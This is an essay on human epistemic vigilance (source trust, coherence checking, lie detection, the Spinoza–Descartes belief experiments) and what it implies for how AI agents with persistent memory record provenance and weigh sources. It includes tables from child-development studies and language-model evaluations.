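# Human epistemic vigilance as a guide to what AI agents should remember

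## Epistemic vigilance and the memory of AI agents

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to guard against misinformation from others. Some assess the source of a message, judging whether the speaker knows the facts and has reason to report them truthfully. Others assess the message, mainly by comparing it with what the listener already believes. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) drew on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to argue that humans have a suite of such mechanisms, and that communication would hardly be worth the risk without them.

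A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a database. Many agents now have a lasting memory, made up of notes that survive the end of a conversation and influence what the agent does weeks later. Much of what goes into those notes is testimony, in the broad sense of any claim that comes from a person, a document, a tool's output or another agent. The designer has to decide which claims to keep, and in what form. People have long done something similar, and psychologists know a fair amount about where they do it well or badly.

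### Why listeners have to be vigilant

Sperber and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in trusting what people say comes from speakers' interests. If honest error were the only danger, believing everybody might be a decent policy, since other people make mistakes about as often as oneself and know things one does not. But a listener spends effort on a message hoping to learn something true and relevant, while the speaker wants to produce an effect and would do best to pick whichever message produces it, true or false. Sometimes the two aims coincide, as when parents teach their children, but often they don't, and then the speaker can benefit from lying.

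If lying benefited speakers too often, listening would do more harm than good, and people would have little reason to listen. Yet people talk constantly, even with those whose interests differ from their own. Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and that this ability probably evolved together with the ability to communicate.

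This argument gives a reason to expect some kind of filter, but a much weaker reason to expect a good one, because "well enough on average" allows for large, systematic gaps. The argument also doesn't establish how the filter works, so experiments are needed to determine both its quality and its mechanism.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk without fear of collision, but they track one another's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. They can relax because everyone is watching a little. Conversation works the same way, since people have less reason to lie when a listener might catch them.

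Listeners assess a source's competence and benevolence. Competence is how likely the source is to know the truth on the matter at hand. Benevolence, which is narrower than general kindness, is how far the source's interests lead it to tell this listener the truth. Both vary with topic, audience and occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she is selling a print. Tracking all this precisely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy.

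Listeners also check the content of a claim against what they already believe, which is called coherence checking. Nobody can test a new claim against everything they know. Sperber and colleagues suggest that this isn't necessary, because understanding a sentence already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and listeners can check the claim against those with little extra effort. When they find a conflict, the outcome depends on the source. A listener dismisses a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. If Gil looks about twenty-two but says he is twenty-nine, the listener corrects the guess. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. If someone who thinks Gil is a doctor hears from reliable Lucy that he is only twenty-two, they have to trust Lucy less or become less sure that Gil is a doctor, so checking content can also change one's opinion of the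 source.

### Understanding, accepting, storing and acting

People can understand a claim without believing it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy assumes Joan is an underpaid academic and objects that champagne is too expensive for her to bring to dinner. Barbara answers, "Joan has money." To make sense of the reply, Andy has to ask what Barbara could mean that would be worth saying if it were true, namely that Joan can easily afford champagne. He can still doubt that she can. On this account, understanding involves tentative trust, which lapses if the listener finds a reason for doubt.

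The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had made the stronger claim that people automatically accept a statement and only afterwards, with effort, reject it. Their participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended later to remember false statements as true. But Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people do not bother to check what is of no use to them.

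Scrutinizing only information that is relevant at the time is a sensible way for a listener to save effort, but it may be a bad rule for an agent's memory. A supplier's shipping time may be irrelevant when an agent first comes across it and decisive a month later, when the agent may no longer be able to check the source carefully.

Storing a claim is also different from accepting it. A person can remember that a neighbour thinks the moon landing was staged without accepting that it was, because the memory is of the neighbour's opinion. People can also act on a claim without fully believing it. Someone might carry an umbrella because of a forecast they half trust, but refuse to sign a contract with the same degree of confidence.

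In practice, an agent accepts a claim when it is willing to use it as a premise without further checking. The software doesn't have to make that decision at any particular moment. A program can save a sentence just because it looked useful, and the language model can later treat it as established fact. The agent then goes from understanding the claim to acting on it without ever assessing whether it is true.

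### Whether to trust by default

Any rule for what an agent remembers has to cover claims from sources the agent knows nothing about. The rule therefore implies a position in a dispute philosophers have had since the eighteenth century, over whether a hearer may believe such claims. Thomas Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to follow the second tendency. Tyler Burge defends a modern version of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the shared idea as a presumptive right to believe what a speaker says unless the hearer has an unanswered reason to think it false or unlikely to be true.

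Hume, by contrast, argued in *Of Miracles* that all confidence in testimony comes from experience of how well reports have matched the facts. Philosophers on this side of the debate think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, called the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Both views have difficult cases, since the presumptive right seems to permit belief in a random blogger, and the demand for positive reasons seems to forbid a traveller to believe a stranger's directions to the hotel.

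Fricker's position is milder than her slogan. She holds that hearers must stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness, mostly without conscious effort. While they do, they may presume that a speaker is sincere, and also competent on everyday matters such as the speaker's own name, tastes or breakfast. On other matters, they need to know something about the speaker. Michaelian (2010, *In defence of gullibility*) objects that research on lie detection suggests such monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Herbert (2025, *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*) adds that social norms keep most speakers honest, which already makes it reliable to believe them without monitoring.

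The setting matters a lot for software. Herbert's argument depends on a high base rate of honesty. Burge's depends on testimony being reliable in "normal conditions", which *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) explains as roughly the conditions in which people evolved and learned to understand speech. It is doubtful that either condition holds for a web page whose author will never meet its readers and may be writing for machines. So it seems better to set the default level of trust by channel and topic than to choose one level for the whole memory.

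### How an agent's memory works

Suppose a tile shop owner uses an agent to order stock and answer customers' questions, and the agent comes across the claim "the Lisbon supplier ships in five days".

The claim first enters the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. The model may also have the claim's surroundings, such as the rest of the web page, the owner's tone, or the table of past orders. When the session ends, all of this disappears unless something saves it.

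The next step is memory admission, the decision whether the claim enters lasting memory and in what form. In some systems the model makes this decision itself; in others a fixed procedure extracts short facts from each conversation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found that systems mostly choose what to keep by how salient it is or how well it compresses. Whether the entry can carry a record of its source is rarely a criterion.

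Consolidation follows, sometimes at once and sometimes much later. The software rewrites raw conversation or notes into shorter entries and merges them with older ones. This keeps the memory small and searchable, but it can also turn "the owner thinks it's about five days" into "it's five days", which omits both the source and the uncertainty.

The result goes into storage, usually a database. A stored entry could hold much more than the sentence itself. Ding and colleagues model a full record as a value (the remembered content) plus seven other fields. These include the provenance (where the claim came from and how it was altered), the scope within which the agent may use it, a timestamp, and a type that marks it as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment. They report that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly. An agent with such a memory has something like source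 amnesia, in which a person remembers a claim but not where they learned it, although the agent may never have stored the source at all.

Weeks later, a customer asks when her tiles will come. Retrieval software searches the agent's memory for relevant entries and copies them into the context window. It may retrieve an old summary instead of newer evidence merely because the summary matches the search better. The model then uses the retrieved entries to promise the customer a date or decide when to place the next order.

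It is not obvious where in this sequence vigilance belongs. Ding and colleagues would add a separate validation step between writing and live memory. A new record would stay in quarantine until a check confirmed that its provenance is trustworthy and that it has current authority to influence action. They call this step the missing gate. Of the works they surveyed, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 touch on validation, most of them only implicitly, by filtering at retrieval. These counts reflect research attention, and commercial products may differ. A check at retrieval has less information to use if the claim's original context has been lost. The sleeper effect in human memory, in which a message that people first discounted gains influence after a delay, is another reason to be wary of late checks.

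### Three channels for the same claim

The agent can get the Lisbon claim from tools and documents, from the user, or from its own inferences. The same seven words could end up in memory in each case, but the reasons to doubt them are quite different.

The supplier is well placed to know how fast it ships, so competence is a minor worry with its web page unless the page is old. Benevolence is a larger worry, because a short shipping time attracts customers. Hume listed witnesses who "have an interest in what they affirm" among the grounds for suspicion, and Joan has such an interest when she sells her own print. The same channel also includes a parcel carrier's tracking tool. The carrier has less reason to flatter the supplier, so the question there is whether its data are complete.

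An agent also needs to establish what a claim means before running a coherence check on it. "Ships in five days" on a supplier's page probably describes when goods leave the warehouse, whereas a customer wants to know when they arrive. If the shop's records show waits longer than five days, the page may still be accurate, but an agent that reads it as a delivery time will wrongly find a contradiction.

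Now suppose the owner types the claim. She wants her agent to have the facts right, so her benevolence is seldom in doubt, at least while the memory serves only her. The issue is how she came to believe the claim. Fricker's presumption of competence would cover what she reports about her name, her tastes and how she spent her morning, but it would not obviously cover another company's shipping times. She may have dealt with the Lisbon supplier for years, or she may have only glanced at its page that morning, in which case her report adds little evidence beyond the page. The memory would need to record the claim's lineage, the chain from an original observation to a report.

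In the last case, the agent infers from records of past deliveries that the supplier ships in five days. The records are testimony, but the conclusion is the agent's own inference, so no speaker's motives lie behind it. The agent's competence still needs checking: whether there were enough deliveries, whether they were typical, and whether it counted from the day of the order or the day of dispatch. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, treats summaries and hypotheses from a language model as proposed beliefs, which the surrounding software must then adopt under explicit rules.

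An inference stored without following such rules can do harm that is easy to miss. Once it is in memory as a plain sentence, the agent cannot tell it from something the supplier or the owner said. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for telling the two apart. If the supplier's page later gives the same figure, a coherence check will show that the page agrees with what the agent "already knows", even though the earlier entry was only the agent's own guess.

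## How people choose whom to believe

Listeners cannot see a speaker's competence or benevolence, so they have to infer them from how often the speaker has been right before, what the speaker stands to gain, or how the speaker looks and sounds. Psychologists have studied all of these cues, and some are far more reliable than others.

### Learning who gets things right

Much of the evidence comes from young children, who rely on other people for most of what they know. In the standard experiment, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One calls a brush a brush, while the other calls it a plate. Then each gives a different made-up name to something the child has never seen, such as a sprinkler head. The child cannot check either name, so any preference must come from how the two people named the familiar objects.

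Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran this experiment with three- and four-year-olds. Children who could consistently say which person was reliable or unreliable later believed the reliable one about the new objects, while the others chose indiscriminately.

Few people outside a laboratory are always right or always wrong, so *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) varied how many mistakes the informants made. About twenty children of each age watched films in which two women named four familiar objects. Then, for each new object, the experimenter asked which woman the child would like to ask, played both women's answers, and asked which name was right. The table shows the percentage of choices that favoured the more accurate woman. Guessing would produce 50%.

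| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Age 3: whom to ask | Age 3: whose name to accept | Age 4: whom to ask | Age 4: whose name to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |

Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate of two women in every comparison. Three-year-olds did no better than chance when both women had made mistakes, even though the gap between three correct answers and none is as large as the gap between four and one. Pasquini and colleagues infer that three-year-olds trust only people who have made no errors, while four-year-olds compare how often each person has been wrong.

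In a second experiment with 57 other children, one woman gave 3 correct names and the other gave 1. Four-year-olds still accepted more names from the more accurate woman, though they showed no preference about whom to ask. Three-year-olds could say which woman had been better at answering, but they didn't use this when choosing whom to ask or believe.

The evidence that three-year-olds follow such a strict rule is weaker than the table suggests. They beat chance in one condition but not in another, which doesn't prove that the two conditions differ, and when Pasquini and colleagues compared conditions directly in the first experiment, they found no significant effect. The improvement with age is much better established. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six. It found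 a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept that informant's claims. A separate review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), gives median effect sizes of 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four for accepting an accurate informant's claim. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Adults also learn advisers' reputations from experience. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave an adviser's opinion compared with their own. People generally gave their own opinion too much weight, but they quickly formed a view of how good each adviser was. Advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

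That asymmetry can make sense where bad advice does serious harm. But an agent that permanently dropped every source after one error would eventually have no sources left, so the four-year-olds' method is better to copy. Software could improve on it by keeping exact counts for each source and topic. The tile shop's agent might record that the Lisbon supplier met seven of its last eight dispatch dates. To do this, it would have to store who made each promise and later check whether it was kept, which it can't do if it saves only the sentence "ships in five days."

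### Using a speaker's intentions

A good track record is less useful if the speaker now wants to mislead. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) separates several abilities that children need to guard against deception. Children as young as three preferred the testimony of a kind person to that of a mean one. They did not understand that what a known liar said was false until they were four. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive, and they got better at this over the next two years.

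In one of their tasks, an informant looked under two cups to see which one hid a sweet, then pointed to a cup. A puppet had warned the child that this informant was a "big liar" who always told lies. To find the sweet, the child had to work out from the lie that it was under the other cup, which takes more than disliking the liar.

Three-year-olds find it especially hard to distrust what someone tells them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled them about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by marking it with an arrow. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who had seen the arrow soon learned to search in the opposite place, but those who had heard her speak kept believing her. The children could evidently learn to reverse a misleading signal, so their difficulty was with speech. Mascaro,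 Morin and Sperber (2017) argue in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting* that children miss deception because they take a trusting stance that supports verbal communication.

The more competent person may also be the less benevolent one. In *When Do Children Trust the Expert?*, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) had preschoolers choose between a mean expert and a nice person with no expertise. The children tended to believe the nice person and even credited them with knowledge. The meta-analysis by Tong, Wang and Danovitch found a similar weakness only at age three. Between four and six, children consistently put knowledge before niceness. The pooled result deserves more weight than a single study, but the disagreement suggests that much depends on how the experimenter conveys expertise. Noticing that someone has misnamed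 a familiar object is probably easier than working out what an expert on some subject ought to know.

The children who followed the nice non-expert let their judgement of the person's benevolence affect their judgement of the person's competence. An agent could easily make the same mistake with its user, taking the tile shop owner's good intentions as a sign that she knows the supplier's schedule. A memory entry that combined competence and benevolence in a single trust score would make this mistake more likely.

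Children may also apply different standards to people and machines. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds judged voice assistants and robots by their past accuracy, but generally trusted even people who had been wrong.

### Demeanour and lie detection

People are quick to judge strangers by their appearance. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated faces in photographs after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Ratings of trustworthiness under the two conditions correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than for attractiveness, so a longer look didn't change people's impressions much. The experiment didn't test whether the impressions were correct.

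People are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

Such judgements are of little use. If 100 out of 1,000 statements are lies, a listener who performs at these average rates would correctly label 47 of them as lies, but would also label 351 of the 900 true statements as lies. Only 12% of the statements the listener labelled as lies would be lies, compared with 10% of all statements. The listener would be right about 60% of the time, whereas somebody who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

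Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory (2014) partly on this result. He argues that people normally don't consider that someone might be lying until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive, a conflict with known facts or a warning from a third party. On his account, they usually uncover lies later, through evidence or a confession, and believing by default works well because most people are honest most of the time. Sperber and colleagues challenge views like this, arguing that listeners could hardly notice a reason for suspicion without already being somewhat vigilant.

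*The evolution of testimony* takes Michaelian's objection to Fricker further, arguing that speakers' honesty does more than listeners' vigilance to make communication reliable. But lie-detection experiments are a better test of how well people read demeanour than of vigilance as a whole. A judge watching a video clip typically cannot look up the speaker's record, ask who is paying, or check the story. Sperber and colleagues accept that even trained people find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds. They think researchers should now study how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation.

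A confident tone, polished prose and stated credentials can influence an agent that reads text in much the same way that faces influence people, and they are easy to fake. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how agents respond to pressure from users, proposes that an agent give no weight to a claim of expertise or consensus if it cannot verify the claim and the user has no record of reliability. Instead, the agent should re-examine the question and consider any reasons the user gives.

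Giving no weight to people's claims about their own expertise is probably too strict in principle, since real doctors do say that they are doctors. It is still a sensible default for a system in which anyone can type the same words. Without it, an agent might save "the user is a logistics expert" because the user said so, and that note could add unearned authority to every later claim the user makes about shipping.

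### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

Language models can often identify the source with the better track record, but they may not follow it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested the two separately with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's.

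Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two observers' track records without changing their current claims. In separate requests, they asked the model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported. They measured how much the swap changed the percentage of answers favouring a given location. A model that always followed the observer with the better record would score 100 points, and one whose answers stayed the same would score 0.

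Here are the results for six of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

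To see how much the records could matter, suppose that the observers' past success rates are their true reliabilities, that they make errors independently, and that nothing else favours either location. The odds that the better observer is right are then

$$\frac{7/8 \times 1/2}{1/8 \times 1/2} = 7,$$

or seven to one. The actual scenarios are less simple. They include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier, and the observers' evidence doesn't fully identify the item. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count either location as the correct answer, and a low score is not automatically a mistake.

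But another model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave much more weight to the order of the reports than to how often each observer had been right, which is hard to defend. Swapping the observers' track records moved its choices by only 0.7 points. In a related test, changing the order of the reports moved them by 44 points, in favour of whichever report came last.

Misreading the records doesn't explain this, because the effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had correctly identified the better observer both before and after the exchange. A more likely explanation is that asking which observer has the better record directs the model to the records, while asking where the binder is requires it to notice them, treat them as relevant and give them enough weight against everything else. If any of these steps fails, the answer will stay the same, and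 the experiment can't show which one failed.

A similar gap appeared in the three-year-olds who could say which woman was better at answering but didn't prefer her answers. Only the behaviour is similar, and the causes may well be different.

Differences in how the models ran could also explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their makers' settings. However, GPT-5.4 also ran on its maker's settings and moved by only 6.3 points, although it responded much more strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence.

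Zhang and colleagues next tried to make three Qwen models use the information they already had. Just before the final question, they inserted one of four things: irrelevant text, a plain restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts arranged as a ledger, or the ledger followed by a rule. The rule was to consider each source's historical reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, but it didn't specify which answer to choose.

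Across all 500 scenarios, the effect of exchanging the records changed as follows:

| Addition before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more, while arranging the facts neatly made little difference. The smallest model barely used the records under any condition, although the rule did make it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin. With these additions, all three models remained perfectly accurate when the scenario included a trusted verification of the answer.

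The rule names the cue that the test measures, so the large increase mainly shows that the bigger models can follow an instruction to use it. This still matters for memory design, because a "source reliability" field in a database may have little effect if the model receives it among many other facts, with no instruction for using it. The retrieval software could put the track record next to the claim and state how to weigh it, or calculate the weight itself. Developers should also swap the sources' track records and check whether the agent's decisions change. Qwen3.8-27B would have scored almost perfectly if it had only been asked which source is more reliable.

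### Allowing for a speaker's interests

A source's track record shows how often it has been right, but its interests may change from one claim to the next. Psychologists have tried to specify exactly how much a listener should discount advice from someone who stands to gain. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, cites research suggesting that a Bayesian model by Oktar and colleagues best captures how people discount such advice. A Bayesian model starts with prior probabilities and updates them using evidence.

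In this model, the speaker cares about a weighted mixture of two rewards. If the listener takes action $a$, the value to the speaker is

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda)R_S(a),$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's own reward, and $\lambda$ measures benevolence from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker tends to make whichever recommendation would lead a naive listener to the actions with the highest joint value. A vigilant listener knows this and reasons backwards, asking how good the option probably is, given that this speaker chose to recommend it.

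A salesman with $\lambda = 0$ who earns a large commission on some tiles would recommend them whether they were good or bad, so his recommendation is no evidence of their quality. A friend with $\lambda$ close to 1 would recommend them only if they were good, so her recommendation is strong evidence. But a large enough commission would make her advice less informative too.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this Bayesian model to test language models. They described recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine, varying how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn. In separate conversations, they asked each language model to rate the speaker's trustworthiness, the appeal of the incentive and the quality of the recommended option. They then checked whether the quality ratings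 matched the Bayesian model's predictions from the language model's own ratings of trust and incentives.

The match was good in these short, explicit scenarios, with a correlation of 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models' judgements correlated with people's at 0.94. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse, with 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. That drop is the more worrying result because an agent's normal job is to help a user.

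Another experiment suggests that more reasoning doesn't necessarily produce more vigilance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a quantity, then could revise their estimate after getting another player's advice or secretly seeing that player's real answer. Like people, they moved less after advice, which the other player might have chosen to influence them, than after seeing the real answer. But when Wu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning first, they moved further towards the other player's number in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, while human participants moved about 35%.

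Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The language models again rated the channel's trustworthiness, the benefit of the deal to the channel, and the quality of the product. This time, the correlations with the Bayesian model were all below 0.2, and some were around zero.

This drop may exaggerate the loss of vigilance. Every segment was a paid advertisement, so the speakers' incentives probably varied much less than in the invented scenarios, and a narrower range tends to reduce a correlation. The advertisements also described the products, which gave the models other reasons for their ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have considered the speaker's competence, which the Bayesian model leaves out.

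Follow-up tests indicate that the problem was partly a failure to consider motives. The researchers added a sentence telling the models to think about why the channel was recommending the product, especially its intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, though it never exceeded 0.31. In most comparisons, the Bayesian model also fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest quarter, so extra detail may have distracted the models from the speaker's interests.

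This is a reason for an agent to record a source's interests when it receives a claim. The tile shop's agent could save "the supplier advertises dispatch within five days", which shows that the claim comes from the seller. If it saved only "the Lisbon supplier ships in five days", a later reminder to consider the speaker's motives would not help, because the note would not show who made the claim.

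The language models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones may be better at noticing incentives but may still misjudge people's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared human ratings of people's motives with those of Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and concluded that the models underrepresented malice. In the Bayesian model, that would be like starting with too high a value for $\lambda$. An agent with this bias could reason correctly about a supplier's incentives and still trust the supplier too much.

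## How people check a claim against what they already believe

A listener who knows little about a speaker can still check a claim against what they already believe. Psychologists disagree about when this check happens. If people believe a claim before checking it, a distraction that prevents the check will leave them believing it even if it is false. If they check the claim while working out what it means, or withhold judgment until they have checked it, distraction should do less harm. Designers of AI agents must similarly choose whether an agent saves a claim before or after checking it.

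### The case for believing first

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced the dispute to Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand an idea before they accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that people accept an idea as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

Gilbert and colleagues explain the difference with a library that has a few novels among millions of factual books. The librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every factual book, so that a book without a tag is one nobody has read yet. Tagging only the novels would save a lot of work, but a new novel would then look like a factual book until somebody read it. In Descartes's account, the mind uses both tags, while in Spinoza's it uses only the red one. Once the librarian has finished, the books are sorted the same way under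 both systems, so an experimenter has to interrupt the work to tell them apart.

Their Hopi experiment, described earlier, had 35 students. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word "true" or "false" appeared, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. In a second experiment, 20 students watched films of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. The table shows how often students later identified the items correctly.

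| Item | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning labelled true | 55% | 58% |
| Word meaning labelled false | 55% | 35% |
| Smile labelled sincere | 60% | 65% |
| Smile labelled fake | 65% | 35% |

The interruption made students worse at identifying false items but not true ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. This happened even when the label came before the face, as it did for half of the smiles, so that students knew a smile was fake before they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to start from disbelief, but the evidence is weak because they analysed only 18 students, each of whom saw a single interrupted face under each condition.

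A third experiment involved no distraction. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged statements about it. They rejected false statements 83.1% of the time, but only 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read the same statement about ten seconds earlier. Familiarity might explain this, since people tend to believe what they have heard before. Gilbert and colleagues point out that students who had earlier judged a false statement, instead of just reading it, did better when they judged it again. But those students could also remember their earlier answer, so the comparison doesn't rule out familiarity.

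False statements could also influence decisions. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, gave people crime reports in which text colour marked some statements as false. Some readers also had to watch for a particular digit while reading. According to a summary on the essay site Read the Sequences, the distracted readers recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. The undistracted readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

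### Checking while reading

*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) reports an experiment in which students automatically accepted false statements only when learning that they were false was uninformative. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true when their falsity said little about a person, as with the statement that someone drinks tea for breakfast. This did not happen with statements such as that someone owns a television, because not owning one suggests an unusual person.

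That result still depended on what people remembered afterwards. In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues tested 16 students immediately after they read each statement. A student might read "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. Someone who takes the person to be an optimist should recognise the word "optimist" quickly. Students took 626 milliseconds on average to recognise such words when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they had not yet been told. If understanding a statement meant believing it, the average for the last group should have been close to 626. This test doesn't depend on remembering which statements were true, but it measures which ideas come easily to mind, which is not quite the same as belief.

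Readers also have no beliefs about Hopi words or glarks to check a claim against. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the interruption experiment with 36 students and statements about the real world. Most people know enough to reject "Soft soap is edible", but few can judge "Tooth paste contains sulfur". For false statements on unfamiliar matters, distraction reduced accuracy from 55% to 45%. When the false statements conflicted with firm knowledge, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. That drop just missed statistical significance, so distraction may have done a little harm there too.

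Richter and colleagues also found that people check claims even when nobody has asked them to. In two further experiments, participants only had to say whether individual words were spelled correctly. The words formed simple statements, and participants had more trouble answering "yes" when the statement was false.

These results fit Sperber and colleagues' proposal that a listener runs two processes at once. One works out how useful a claim would be if it were true, and the other assesses whether to trust it. Either process may stop early if it has too little information, as probably happens when a student reads what a Hopi word means.

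### Belief or guesswork

There is a simpler explanation for the interruption results. People who have forgotten a label still have to answer, and they may guess "true". Suppose someone remembers a label with probability $m$ and otherwise guesses "true" with probability $g$. Their chances of answering correctly are

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true}) = m + (1-m)g,$$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{false}) = m + (1-m)(1-g).$$

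Suppose people remember whether a statement was labeled true or false with probability $m = 0.4$, and otherwise guess "true" with probability $g = 0.5$. They will get 70% of both the true and the false statements right. If distraction reduces $m$ to 0.2 and raises $g$ to 0.7, they will get 76% of the true statements right but only 44% of the false ones. Someone looking only at these scores could conclude that distraction harmed memory only for the "false" labels, when it halved memory for both.

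The experiment with smiling faces fits this explanation closely. After an interruption, students correctly identified 65% of the sincere smiles and 35% of the fake ones. They called about 65% of the smiles sincere whatever the label had been, so their answers give no evidence that they remembered the labels.

Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether students were guessing. In the Hopi experiment, students judged 8% of the statements they had never seen to be false and only 3% to be true, and interruption did not make them take longer to answer. But people may guess differently about a statement they remember reading, since they may assume that others usually tell them the truth.

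The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains that the psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder suspected guessing had distorted the earlier evidence. In 2013, they used a more detailed version of the model above to separate guessing from memory. Participants read trivia statements from Hans, who was always right; Paul, who was always wrong; and Fritz, who was right half the time. Participants who knew this in advance remembered which statements came from Hans or Paul better than those who had seen only the names. They remembered truth and falsity equally well, which suggests that people use both of Descartes's tags. They were much worse at remembering that a statement had come from Fritz and was therefore uncertain.

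When the same two researchers later added a distraction, it damaged memory for both labels on trivia statements. With Hopi words, the raw scores reproduced the original pattern, but after the researchers corrected for guessing, the scores showed that distraction had damaged memory only for "true". With both kinds of material, distracted participants were more likely to guess "true". Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that distraction produced extra "true" answers when participants had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure".

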